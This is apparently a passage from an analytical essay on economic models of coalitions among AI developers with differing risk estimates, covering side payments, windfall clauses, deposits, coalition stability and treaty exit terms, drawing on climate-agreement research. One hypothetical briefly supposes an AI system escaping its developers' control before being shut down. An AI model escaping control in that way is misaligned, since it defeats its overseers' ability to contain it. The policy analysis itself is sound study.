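A country that suffers four times as much damage as the others can pay three of them to join. Two such countries together can pay only one. A treaty with three or more such countries is unstable, because each would rather leave and let the rest pay.

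Disagreement about AI risk resembles a difference in damage more than a difference in cost. Since p and L enter the perceived surplus only as a product, an actor that puts the risk at 19% values a pact as if it were 19 times as exposed as an actor with the same loss that puts it at 1%. Payments can enlarge a coalition when actors differ in this way. The comparison is imperfect because A and B face the same catastrophe and at least one of them is wrong about how likely it is, whereas rising seas really do harm a low-lying island more than a mountainous country.

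An earlier model by Barrett (2001) suggests why a large difference helps. As Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge describe it, there are two types of country, and each country can choose only whether to pollute or abate. When the types differ strongly, the less affected countries would certainly stay out of a treaty without transfers, so payments bring in members that would not have joined otherwise. Barrett finds that transfers can then support far more cooperation. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge confirm this in a model where countries can choose any level of emissions, and also find that participation rises with the size of the difference.

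Simulations of real economies are also encouraging, but their results depend heavily on how the transfers work. Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus (2005), in *Optimal Transfers and Participation Decisions in International Environmental Agreements*, design transfers that use members' money and outside funds to make the agreements with the highest overall welfare self-enforcing. In a model that links the economy to the climate, they find that suitable transfers may persuade almost all countries to sign. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge point out that different transfer schemes gave different outcomes in that model. In the AI example, C or D might provide outside funds by paying towards the leaders' pact without joining it.

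One widely used kind of payment rule starts from what each member could get by leaving. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations* (Singer and Musacchio, 2010) applies a version devised by McGinty to space debris. In the model, twelve spacefaring nations or groups decide how many of their old satellites to remove from orbit. Each coalition member first receives what it would earn if it alone left, and the members then divide the rest in proportion to their benefits relative to their costs. Of 4,096 possible coalitions, 1,280 are stable. The stable coalition that removes the most satellites combines the three nations with the most launches and the three with the fewest, and achieves 46% of what all twelve would achieve together.

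The choice of rule could matter a good deal to A and B. In case 2, where A puts the risk at 19% and B at 1%, their pact has a total surplus of 4. A would get 1.9 by leaving if B still held back, and B would get 0.1 by leaving if A still held back. That leaves 2 to divide, and McGinty's rule gives almost all of it to A, who has the higher estimate and lower cost. B would receive about 7.3. Dividing the whole surplus equally would raise B's payment to 9.1.

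Grabisch and colleagues propose another rule, which pays each country the average of what it adds to the coalition's worth by joining, taken over the sequences in which the coalition could form. They exclude any sequence that would leave a country worse off than acting alone. The rule suits agreements that remain partial because it does not assume that every country eventually joins. Even a good rule may need revision. Weikard and Dellink (2008) find this in *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations* for transfers that were optimal in a treaty without renegotiation.

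Members can also reward one another without money. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares sanctions on outsiders with "connection", a set of benefits for members that includes shared technology and lower tariffs. Both sustain coalitions of similar size, but connection leaves the regions richer in total, while sanctions cut emissions more. One likely reason sanctions cut more is that, in the paper's equations, connection multiplies what members earn from activities that produce emissions, so it encourages some of the harm the coalition exists to prevent. Rewarding an AI developer with computing power could have the same drawback.

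### Sharing the prize

AI researchers have proposed several kinds of reward, mostly to make an AI race less intense rather than to pay a particular sceptic. The best known is the windfall clause, under which developers promise to give away a large share of any extremely large profits from AI. Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study when developers would gain by signing one.

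They build on the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which each developer trades speed for safety. A developer takes more risks when its lead is small and when it strongly dislikes the idea of a rival winning. A windfall clause reduces that dislike because most of the prize goes to the same good causes whoever wins.

Suppose two developers each regard a victory by the other as half as bad as a disaster. The leader's advantage equals a fifth of the speed a developer would give up to be fully safe. Without a clause, the leader takes so few precautions that it has only a 40% chance of avoiding disaster. Now suppose both pledge 71% of the prize to causes they consider poor substitutes for keeping the money, so that losing the whole prize to those causes would be 40% as bad as a disaster. The leader then chooses full safety. On a scale where keeping the whole prize is worth 1, the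 leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71, and its rival's rises from 0.20 to 0.57.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should bind only if every competitor signs. A developer then risks nothing by signing before the others. They find that developers gain from a clause in a wide range of conditions, and more often when the race is more dangerous.

That last result would discourage a sceptical leader from signing. A leader that would be fully safe without a clause can only lose by signing, since it gives away part of the prize and gets no extra safety. A sceptical leader believes it is in roughly this position. It might also doubt that a rival would keep its promise, since a winner with extremely powerful AI could be able to obstruct the courts.

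Tan proposes a different kind of sharing, in which the actor that deploys AGI first gives part of the prize to its rival. If S is the rival's share and π is the chance that a system is safe, the share needed to prevent premature deployment is

S = (1 − π) × D / (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D)

where D is each actor's loss from a catastrophe and I is the cost of deployment. With a 90% chance of safety, a loss of 100 and a cost of 10, the rival must get a third. Each actor then waits until the prize reaches about 33 instead of 11, which is also the point at which deployment starts to benefit the two actors together. If the loss is 1,000, the share rises to about 48%.

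Sharing the prize with the second mover restrains sceptics too. Fear of catastrophe cancels out of Tan's race, so actors hold back because the reward for coming first is smaller. A sceptic that thinks any system has a 99% chance of being safe would still wait until the prize reached about 30 if the second mover received a third of it. But a sceptic that expects to win must first agree to share, and it would count the promised share as part of its cost of restraint.

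### Deposits posted in advance

Tan's other remedy makes unsafe deployment more expensive. Before deploying AGI, a developer would deposit capital with an independent custodian or in a catastrophe bond. It would lose that capital if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. The penalty has to come before a disaster because nobody would be left to collect damages after an existential one.

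In Tan's model, a liability of 2D, or 200 when D is 100, makes a developer wait as long as the two actors' combined interests require. Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, so the full liability is practical only for disasters that society would survive. A liability of 50 would still raise the prize at which a developer deploys from about 11 to about 17.

The necessary sum also depends on what triggers the penalty. In Tan's equations, the developer pays only if its system proves unsafe, which has a 10% chance in this example, although under the written proposal it pays for every uncertified deployment. If the developer is certain to lose its deposit when it deploys without a certificate, a deposit of 20 has the same effect as a liability of 200 that it owes only if the system proves unsafe.

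The difference between a certain loss and a liability for unsafe systems matters most for sceptics. A developer that sees only a 1% chance of an unsafe system treats a liability of 200 as an expected cost of 2, and deploys once the prize reaches about 12. A certain loss of 20 would make it wait until the prize reached about 30. Penalties for skipping an agreed test can therefore restrain a sceptic far better than penalties for causing a disaster it does not expect.

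However, a deposit doesn't pay the sceptic, who has no reason to volunteer for one. Tan assumes a regulator imposes it. In a voluntary pact, locking up capital would add to B's cost of restraint, and the other members would have to cover that too. Tan also warns that a leader might willingly lose its deposit if winning brought complete dominance, and so recommends combining deposits with a shared prize.

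### Joint computing power and a fee on each deal

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* proposes a voluntary intermediary instead of a regulator that can compel anyone. The intermediary would find pairs of developers that could profit by sharing computing power, data or technical discoveries. It would charge a fee on each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. "Pigouvian" describes a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to others.

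The paper assumes that developers rarely make such deals themselves because they would have to find assets that fit together, settle who owns the results and check each other's compliance. Suppose two developers have AI programmes worth 100 each, and cooperation would raise their combined value by a tenth, or 20. If arranging the deal themselves would cost 25, they won't make it. If an intermediary arranges it for a fee of 8, each developer gains 6, and the fee goes to alignment research.

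A sceptic can accept this offer without changing its mind about the danger, because its reward is commercial. But the scheme does not require restraint. Each deal makes the participants' programmes more valuable and brings deployment closer, which is the harm the fee has to offset. A coalition could make access to the deals conditional on restraint. In case 2, a deal worth 6 to B would then reduce the bill from 7.1 to 1.1, provided the shared resources did not also help B build more dangerous systems.

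The biggest weakness is that some alignment research also makes AI more capable. If more than a critical share of the funded work has this effect, no number of deals will let safety catch up. Under a stricter calculation in the paper, if any of the work has this effect, a very large volume of deals eventually makes things worse, because the race speeds up in proportion to the spending while safety accumulates more slowly. Even if none of the work makes AI more capable, doubling the volume of deals shortens the time needed by only about 30% when almost all progress on safety depends on the fund.

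The fee is also hard to set, since the right amount depends on the cost of catastrophe and on how much each deal speeds up deployment. A sceptic would calculate a much lower fee than a worried developer, but might still pay the higher one if it gained more than that from the deal. National programmes could ignore the intermediary, and export controls already prevent most deals between American and Chinese developers, so the scheme would mainly connect developers within one bloc. The scheme would also need to start well before any developer was close to deploying AGI.

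### When the money is due

A promise to compensate B after a catastrophe would be worthless, because the catastrophe might destroy both the payer and B. Both sides would value a promise to pay after a safe period, but by slightly different amounts.

In case 2, the leaders' pact removes nine-tenths of the risk. Under the pact, A still estimates a 1.9% chance of catastrophe, while B estimates 0.1%. A could promise to pay B at the end of the period if no catastrophe has happened. B thinks it has a 99.9% chance of being paid, so it needs a promise of about 7.11 instead of 7.1 now. A thinks it has only a 98.1% chance of having to pay, so its expected cost is about 6.97. Ignoring interest, A expects to save about 0.13 by paying later.

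The saving from delaying payment is too small to justify much inconvenience. If B saw a 2% chance that A would break its promise, B would ask for enough extra to cancel the saving. The saving could also disappear if B had to borrow at a higher rate than A. The stronger reason to delay payment is that B might take the money and then leave the coalition. Paying in instalments limits that risk and spreads B's income over the years in which B bears the cost of restraint. A custodian could hold the money so that B did not have to rely on A's promise.

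Shared prizes have the same timing, since developers can divide profits only if AI has not destroyed the economy that produces them. A sceptic is nearly certain that the economy will survive, so it should find the promise attractive. A very worried payer may think the promise is cheap, especially if the pact leaves much of the danger in place. If A thought there was still a 30% chance of catastrophe after signing, a promise to pay 10 at the end would cost it only 7 in expectation, while B might value it at close to 10.

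### Sceptics who only claim to be sceptics

Paying sceptical members to join gives members a reason to understate their estimates of the risk. Suppose A puts the risk at 19% and B privately puts it at 10%. B would gain 1 from the pact without any payment. If B convinces A that its estimate is only 1%, B can collect a payment of 7.1, for a total gain of 8.1.

A will suspect this, which can hurt an honest sceptic. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to put the risk at 1% or at 10%, and can make only one offer. If A offers 7.1, B accepts in either case and A gains 4. If A offers nothing, B accepts only if its estimate is 10%, so A has an even chance of gaining 11.1, for an expected gain of 5.55. A does better by offering nothing, so if B really is a sceptic, the pact fails even though both could have gained from it. A would offer the 7.1 only if it thought the chance that B was bluffing was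 below about 36%.

This reasoning also depends on A sticking to its single offer. If B expects a better offer after refusing, it has reason to refuse the first one whatever it believes. The prospect of payment can also reduce cooperation among countries that conceal nothing. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge describe a model by Hoel and Schneider in which countries differ only in the social cost of staying outside a treaty. In that model, allowing transfers reduces the number of members unless the treaty already includes everyone, because a country that hopes to be paid has less reason to join without payment.

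Payers have the opposite temptation, to seem less worried than they are. In case 3, A and D could give up to 12.8 between them. If A claims it can give only 2 and D only 5, their offers total 7, which is 0.1 too little, and the pact fails.

The coalition can discourage false claims about belief by basing payments on members' costs rather than their stated beliefs. If it reimburses B's whole cost of 8 whatever B thinks of the danger, B gains nothing by understating its estimate. In case 2, A pays 0.9 more than the minimum and is still 3.1 better off. B would then have reason to exaggerate its costs, but outsiders can check revenue and investment plans more easily than opinions about catastrophe. The coalition would also sometimes pay a member that would have joined for nothing.

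Commitment by the worried members can also help, depending on what they commit to. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge contrast their model with one by Petrakis and Xepapadeas, in which the countries most harmed by pollution first commit to cooperate and then pay the others. If the difference in damage is large enough, every country joins. In the AI example, A would do better to commit to a conditional offer that states the payment, the restraint required of B, and A's intention to race if B refuses. B may doubt that A would race if A is known to fear racing, and an actor that would pause alone, like A in case 4, could not make the threat believable.

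### Persuasion instead of payment

Each percentage point that B adds to its risk estimate lowers the minimum payment it needs by 0.9. At 5% B needs 3.5, and at 8.9% it needs nothing. In case 2, raising B's estimate from 1% to 8.9% would save A the whole payment of 7.1. A programme of research and discussion with a one-in-five chance of achieving this would be worth up to about 1.4 to A, provided that A could still pay B if the programme failed.

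Past attempts give little reason to rely on persuasion. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's worried and sceptical forecasters. The talk at Harvard did not make the self-described experts more worried, and they were the listeners most like the people who advise a leading developer or a government.

Honest investigation can change A's estimate as well as B's. If the two leaders studied the evidence together and both settled on 10%, A would gain 3 and B would gain 1, with no payment. If both settled on 7%, A would gain only 0.3 and B would lose 1.7, so no payment could make the pact worthwhile for both. Their combined gain is positive only if their shared estimate is above 7.8%. An actor that cares only about getting the pact signed might therefore prefer advocacy to investigation, but one that wants to avoid a bad bargain should welcome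 investigation, because A would be paying a lot for very little if B turned out to be right.

### By whose estimate the deal is good

A and B can both sign in case 2 even though one thinks the danger is 19 times as likely as the other does. Economists usually call a deal an improvement if everyone it affects prefers it, but their agreement is a weaker reason to call it one when it depends on contradictory beliefs about the facts. Mongin (2016) examines this problem in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. In a wager, the simplest example, both sides expect to gain, but the money only moves from one to the other.

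*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) adds a second requirement. Everyone must prefer the deal by their own beliefs, and there must be at least one belief that, if they all shared it, would make the deal good for all of them. A pure wager fails because no shared belief can make both sides expect to win. The pact in case 2 passes because, if A pays B 7.1, B gains at any shared estimate above 1% and both gain at 14.6% or higher. This is possible because restraint reduces a danger to both leaders, whereas a wager only moves money between them.

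The pact can pass this test and still be a bad bargain for A. If the true risk is 1%, A gives up 6 in restraint and 7.1 in payment for a benefit of 0.9, so it loses 12.2, while B breaks even. If the true risk is 10%, A loses 4.1 and B gains 8.1, so the pact benefits the two together, but A has paid too much. If the true risk is 19%, as A believes, A gains 4 and B, the sceptic, gains 16.2, about four times as much.

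Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) propose a stricter standard in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*. They judge an outcome efficient only if it is efficient under every reasonable belief, including every average of the parties' own beliefs. This standard does not settle whether the leaders' pact is efficient, because the pact is wasteful for them at a shared estimate of 5% and worthwhile at 10%, and both figures lie between 1% and 19%.

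Consent is a reasonable defence of the pact if A is a company risking the money of owners who understand the bet. It is a weaker defence if A is a government whose taxpayers mostly share B's view. Neither leader's consent settles whether the pact is justified for people outside it. Slower AI progress might deprive them of medical or economic benefits, but it would also make them safer if A is right.

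The members can make a deal less dependent on one side's beliefs by choosing who pays. In case 3, if A contributes its maximum of 4.8 towards B's 7.1, A gains only if the risk is above 12%. If D pays the full 7.1, D gains only if the risk is above 9%. If A pays 1.05 and D pays 6.05, all three members gain at any shared estimate above about 7.8%. A and D should therefore prefer this split if they are unsure of their estimates and want a pact that no member will regret if the risk proves lower than they feared.

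## Checking that the coalition holds together

A profitable coalition is not always stable. Economists call a coalition internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. Grabisch and colleagues trace both conditions to a 1983 paper on price-fixing cartels.

The table applies them to the baseline pact, in which all four actors put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and only the leaders, A and B, restrain themselves. Switching means leaving the pact for A or B, while the other leader stays in, and joining it for C or D.

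| Actor | Position | Gain if it keeps its position | Gain if it switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Member | 3 | 1 |
| B | Member | 1 | 1 |
| C | Outsider | 9 | 6 |
| D | Outsider | 9 | 8 |

The pact passes both tests, but B would do just as well by leaving. A's restraint alone would still remove a tenth of the danger, which is worth 1 to B, the same as B's net gain from staying. B prefers to stay only if it puts the risk above 10%, the estimate at which it would match A's restraint. However, B is better off with the pact than with no pact if it puts the risk at 8.9% or higher. At 9.5%, for example, B would gain 0.55 by staying but 0.95 by leaving.

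The gap between the two thresholds is narrow because one leader can do little alone. If A's restraint alone removed 60% of the danger, B's would add only 0.3 to r. B would still gain from the pact if it put the chance of catastrophe above 8.9%, but it would stay only if its estimate were above 26.7%. A member the coalition can't do without is harder to recruit but has less reason to leave.

The 10% threshold assumes that A will hold back whatever B does. In the baseline, A would lose 5 by holding back alone, so it would probably go back to racing if B left. B would then gain nothing by leaving, and the 8.9% threshold would apply. The 10% threshold matters if B can cheat without A noticing, or if A is so worried that it would hold back alone.

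Whether a coalition holds together depends largely on what a departing member expects the others to do. Early treaty models assumed that the remaining members would stay together, and usually found stable coalitions of only two or three countries. Other economists assumed that any departure would end the agreement, which makes cooperation among all countries possible. Models with "farsighted" countries fall between these extremes, because each country works out who else would leave or join in response. In *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, the numbers of coalitions and signatories do not depend on certain kinds of differences between countries, and the treaties survive renegotiation.

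Grabisch and colleagues also add a penalty for leaving, either in money or in reputation, and find that it can make larger coalitions stable. With a penalty of 2, B would stay at any estimate above 7.5%, but it gains from the pact only above 8.9%. At an estimate of 8%, B would lose 0.8 by staying and 1.2 by leaving, so it would stay in a pact it regretted signing. A sceptic that foresees this will be more reluctant to join.

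### Two possible payers

In case 3, A puts the risk at 12%, B at 1%, C at 17% and D at 10%. Either C or D can supply the 2.3 that the leaders lack, but each would rather the other did. C gets 15.3 if D pays and C contributes nothing, but only 10 if C joins, restrains itself and covers the shortfall. D gets 9 if C pays and 5.7 if D joins and pays. If neither pays, the pact fails and both get nothing.

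Each should therefore pay if it is sure that the other won't, which gives both a reason to appear unwilling. With suitable payments, A and B can form a stable coalition with either of them.

A coalition of all four would have a total surplus of 18 but could not be stable. C could leave and get 15.3 while D paid, and D could leave and get 9 while C paid. They would need a combined 24.3 to stay, which is more than the total surplus.

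### Unequal harm from a catastrophe

The closest evidence on whether such coalitions last comes from climate economics. Most of the relevant models vary how much a catastrophe would harm each country, while a few vary what policymakers believe.

*Climate thresholds and heterogeneous regions* (Emmerling, Kornek and colleagues, 2020) assumes that warming beyond a threshold would cost every region a further 4% of its economic output in each later period. In the simpler of its two numerical models of the economy and climate, an agreement among all eleven regions would keep warming below a threshold of 2.5°C. Eight of the regions are "pivotal", meaning that if any one of them left, the rest would let warming pass the threshold.

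Six of the eight, including the United States, Europe and India, prefer to stay but would leave if there were no threshold. China and the Middle East prefer to leave, even though leaving would trigger the extra damage, because cutting emissions would cost them too much. Japan, Russia and the remaining region would leave because the others would make up for their absence. With a threshold of 3°C, every region prefers to leave.

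At nearly every threshold tested, almost every region in this model does better under the full agreement than with no cooperation. Yet at most thresholds, most regions would rather leave. Payments between regions stabilise the full agreement in only nine of the 45 combinations of threshold and damage tested. Results from the more detailed model, in which changing energy systems takes longer and costs more, are less hopeful because the threshold rarely changes a region's decision.

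Doubt about the danger weakens the agreement further. When Emmerling and colleagues assume an even chance that crossing the threshold does no extra damage, the number of regions in their simpler model that prefer to stay in the agreement falls from six to four. All the regions share this doubt, so the test is closer to lowering everyone's p than to making members disagree.

Cai and colleagues find that the threat of a climate tipping point makes the stable coalition smaller. Their results differ partly because the probability of tipping rises gradually with temperature, so a region that leaves the coalition makes a disaster slightly more likely but does not trigger it immediately. The threat encourages every region to cut emissions, but it also makes free riding more attractive, and the second effect is stronger in their numerical results. The stable coalition also shrinks as the planet warms.

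The four-actor example is more like the first of these studies, since most of the danger returns as soon as either leader leaves. If AI risk depended a little on each of many developers, a coalition would be less likely to hold together. In the earlier case of ten identical developers, four could form a profitable coalition, gaining 0.5 each, but any one of them could get 3 by leaving while the other three stayed.

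A coalition can also keep a less exposed member by asking less of it. *Catastrophe and Cooperation* (Heijnen and Dam, 2018) models equally productive countries that would each permanently lose a different share of their output in a catastrophe. They can spend to make the catastrophe less likely, and cooperation ends if any country breaks the agreement. Sharing the spending equally would be cheapest overall, but countries with little exposure join only if they are asked to spend little. The best stable agreement usually reduces the danger somewhat less than the ideal one would, but much more than countries would without cooperating.

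Lighter duties would not help much with B in case 3. At an estimate of 1%, B would accept duties costing at most 0.9, about a ninth of what full restraint costs it. In Heijnen and Dam's model, other countries can spend more to make up for a reluctant one, but A cannot make up for B this way because B's systems would remain dangerous.

Heijnen and Dam also find that more patient countries may spend less on prevention. In their model, spending can only postpone the catastrophe, so a very patient government gives more weight to the world after it. The threat of ending cooperation is also a weaker deterrent, since nobody can carry it out once the catastrophe has happened. This is more of a concern for an AI pact that only delays a dangerous system than for one that uses the delay to make the system safe.

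Differences in exposure can prevent any stable coalition from forming. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements – The Impact of Heterogeneity among Countries on Stability*, compare two groups of ten countries. In the first, all ten are equally sensitive to pollution, and two of them can form a stable coalition. In the second, five are 2.2 times as sensitive as the others, and no two countries can form a stable coalition.

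Part of the reason is that outsiders emit more when members emit less, because each additional unit of pollution then does less harm. In the model, outsiders undo about a quarter of the pair's cuts in the uniform group. If two of the sensitive countries cooperate in the mixed group, outsiders undo about a third, and the pair ends up worse off than with no agreement. Total emissions are still lower in the mixed group because sensitive countries cut more on their own, so a smaller coalition does not always mean more danger.

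These results assume no payments between countries, which, as Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge found, can make unequal exposure an advantage.

### Unequal beliefs about a catastrophe

In *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Climate Catastrophes*, Kiseleva (2016) assumes that policymakers disagree about the facts. Strong sceptics deny both that people cause climate change and that it could be catastrophic. Weak sceptics accept that emissions cause warming but deny that a catastrophe is possible, while "science-based" policymakers accept both claims. Each policymaker chooses a policy based on their own expectations, and these policies together determine total emissions. Kiseleva argues that the world can avoid a catastrophe even if all policymakers are sceptics.

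Kagan (2013) measures a policymaker's scepticism by the probability they give to climate change having causes other than emissions. Moderate sceptics still make large cuts to emissions, and even a complete sceptic does not let them grow without limit. But if emissions do drive climate change, scepticism causes significant losses.

Both results give some reason to hope that sceptics will do part of what is needed without a treaty. The four-actor example rules this out by making restraint all or nothing. If developers could slow down partially, a leader that put the risk at 5% might agree to delay its riskiest project when it would lose little by doing so.

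The two types of sceptic in Kiseleva's model also correspond to different terms in the surplus formula. A weak sceptic resembles B in case 3, which has a low p but accepts that restraint would reduce the danger. A strong sceptic would also put r at zero, because it thinks cutting emissions has no effect. Raising a strong sceptic's p would not be enough to make it join.

*Climate Change Adaptation under Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Nutz and Stebegg, 2021) models firms that also disagree, in their case about future climate impacts. Each firm maximises its expected profit according to its own beliefs. The firms' efforts to reduce the damage are substitutes, so if one firm does less, the others have more reason to act. The two AI leaders are in the opposite position, because each has less reason to hold back if the other does not. For a leader that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, restraint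 is worth 8 if the other leader also holds back, but only 1 if it does not. A worried leader therefore has less reason to hold back when the other is sceptical.

None of these three models tests whether a coalition would last. The models by Emmerling, Heijnen, Diamantoudi and their co-authors do, but they vary damages or costs rather than beliefs. A low p and a low L have the same effect on a single decision with fixed estimates, but the difference matters much more over several years. A low-lying country remains exposed to rising seas whatever its government believes, whereas a new experiment or a change of leader can halve a government's p in a week. When two actors disagree about p, evidence that supports one of them weakens the other's reasons for the deal.

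### Experiments with a shared loss

A coalition can pass both stability tests and still fail if its members do not trust one another. In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a game that shows how. Six players start with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds, each player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, they keep whatever money they have left. Otherwise, they lose it with a probability they know from the start.

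A player who contributes a fair share of the target, €20, has €20 left. If nobody contributes, each player keeps on average €36 when the probability of loss is 10%, €20 when it is 50%, and €4 when it is 90%. The break-even estimate is therefore 50%.

In the 2008 experiment, none of the ten groups facing a 10% risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and five of ten at 90%. The other five groups at 90% failed even though success would have left their members with five times as much as contributing nothing. If every member of a group paid their fair share, none could have gained by stopping, so the bargain was both profitable and stable. Without a binding agreement, the players still had to work out who would pay.

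Later versions made the players unequal. In one, researchers assigned 240 students to groups of six, and some players inherited more money than others. Unequal groups reached the target less often, and groups whose players could announce their intended contributions did better. Groups whose players had different amounts to lose did no worse than equal groups.

Not knowing how much is enough causes more trouble. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with groups of ten. Groups that knew the exact threshold usually reached it, while groups that knew only a wide range usually fell short. Emmerling and colleagues explain why in theory. If members know the threshold and have done just enough to reach it, anyone who stops contributing will bring on the disaster. If they don't know the threshold, stopping only makes the disaster more likely. AI developers are in the second position, since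 nobody knows how much restraint would be enough.

### An experimental AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when a rival might overtake them. They recruited 338 people online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each additional round had a 20% chance of being the last.

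The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied shared it. But a winner or joint winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices the player had made, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose safety would each earn 59. If both always chose unsafely, each could expect about 61 in the 10% version, 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version. Cheating a little was still very tempting, because one unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize against a player who always chose safety. In the 90% version, that choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback and raised the expected payoff from 59 to about 99.

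The researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. Players made unsafe choices about as often in the 90% version as in the 60% version, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In further analysis, players who were level and had just chosen safety had about 1.8 times the odds of making an unsafe choice if their rival had just made one.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind made unsafe choices more often than players who were ahead. But when both had just chosen safety, the link between race position and the next choice was statistically significant only if the analysis controlled for each player's first move. Fernández Domingos and Han call these findings exploratory and warn that they do not establish cause and effect.

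If the pattern holds for real developers, a coalition should worry more about a member that thinks it is losing than about one that tolerates risk. Regular evidence that the other members are complying might then do more to prevent defections than repeated warnings about the danger.

The experiment does not test a safety coalition directly, because each player's setback harmed only that player. The group games do have a shared loss, but the researchers tell everyone its probability, so players have no reason to disagree about it as A and B do. In both kinds of game, individuals play for small sums over a few rounds. A government's decisions also depend on ministries, elections and military advice, and a company's depend on investors and on staff who may leave. These influences might slow defection or make restraint harder to sustain. The success rates of student groups therefore don't show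 how often real pacts would survive.

### When members change their estimates

In case 3, with D as the payer, the three members' estimates add up to 23%. Their costs total 15 and r × L is 90, so the sum of their estimates must stay at or above 16.7%. If A's and B's estimates stay the same and D's drops below about 3.7%, the coalition fails because no set of payments can leave all three better off than with no pact.

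D might want to leave much sooner. If the members first divide the gains equally, D pays 6.1 and gives up 1 through its own restraint, so it loses from the pact once its estimate drops below 7.9%. Between 3.7% and 7.9%, the coalition can survive only if A pays more or B accepts less. The limit rises from 3.7% to 5.1% if each leader believes it could leave and still benefit from the other's restraint, because both must then receive enough to make staying worthwhile. C could replace D, unless C has lowered its own estimate for the same reasons.

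Several years without a catastrophe could easily lead D to lower its estimate by too much. Suppose D thinks the true risk without a pact is equally likely to be 19% or 1%, which averages to its estimate of 10%. The pact removes nine-tenths of that risk, leaving 1.9% or 0.1%, so a catastrophe during the period would be unlikely in either case. If none happens, D should lower its estimate of the risk without a pact only from 10% to 9.9%. If there had been no pact, the same safe period would have justified lowering it to 9.1%.

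*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* likewise treats an absence of AI incidents as only weak evidence that countries can safely relax an agreement. A coalition that works well produces little evidence that it was needed. After years without incidents, A may credit the coalition, while B may say that the danger was never serious.

B, the sceptic, needs stronger evidence to change its decision than D does. To raise its estimate from 1% to its break-even level of 8.9%, B must see evidence that is almost ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. D's estimate would fall from 10% to below 3.7% after evidence only three times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. In this example, moderately reassuring news could end the coalition, while equally strong bad news would not be enough for B to join without a payment.

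A warning incident can also move members' estimates in opposite directions. Suppose an AI system escapes its developers' control, but they shut it down before it does much harm. A might think the escape is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that avoids it, and raise its estimate from 12% to 21%. D might see the successful shutdown as evidence that safeguards work. If D thinks the incident is three times as likely in a world that avoids catastrophe, its estimate falls from 10% to 3.6%. The pact can survive this split because A now gains enough to pay B without D's help. It could also survive if their reactions were reversed. A's estimate would then fall to 4.3%, so A would need a payment too, but D's would rise to about 18%, and D would gain enough to pay both leaders.

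How people read new evidence can depend on what they believed before. *Beliefs, evidence, and climate action* (2026) examines estimates of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. When the UN's climate panel narrowed its likely range, a policymaker who took the new range at face value would have had less reason to act than before. But one who combined the new evidence with the old might have had more reason to act, even if the earlier report had not persuaded them to do more.

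Concern after a disaster may also fade before governments can agree. Sansone (2026) matched temperature records to a long-running survey of British households and found that extreme heat raised concern about the climate by about 3% of its average level, but only for two to three months. Over several years, concern rose about two points less on a 100-point scale among the people most exposed to unusual temperatures than among similar people who were not exposed.

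Milinski and Stefania Innocenti of the University of Oxford tested the effect of warning events in a version of the common-fund game. Some groups suffered simulated extreme weather during the ten rounds, but even repeated damage did not reliably strengthen cooperation, according to the Max Planck Society's *'Extortionate' free riders undermine climate protection*. Survey answers and small contributions differ greatly from decisions about frontier AI, but they are a reason not to design a coalition that depends on a future shock to bring sceptics in.

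### Terms for ending the agreement

Estimates will change, so members need to know before they sign how the agreement can end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a pact between NATO members and China that caps the computing power used to train an AI system. The parties would raise the cap in stages once they met agreed conditions.

The paper recommends an initial term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to cover preparations for catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI systems that escape human control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the pact by two years or end it. Any party could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

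Four months is short for a treaty. It matches the fastest time so far for building a major AI data centre, and is meant to let members respond if a country outside the pact starts to catch up. If no outsider could realistically catch up, the paper proposes leaving out the right to withdraw.

The paper reviews eight earlier agreements or pairs of agreements and finds none that specifies what its members must achieve before the whole treaty ends. Most deal instead with a country that wants to leave early. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

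The recommended plan lets the parties decide whether an AI pact is still needed, partly because some will be more worried than others. If they thought it unlikely that all of them would agree, they could instead name a smaller group whose consent would be enough. Another option would be to ask a council of experts how much more likely a catastrophe would be without the pact (p × r), but a government might disagree with the council's estimate, or accept it and still be more willing to take the risk.

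In case 3, that group would have to include both leaders, since the pact achieves little if either is missing. With the original estimates, B could also ask for more than its minimum of 7.1 at each renewal, since the other two members could give up to 12.8 without being worse off.

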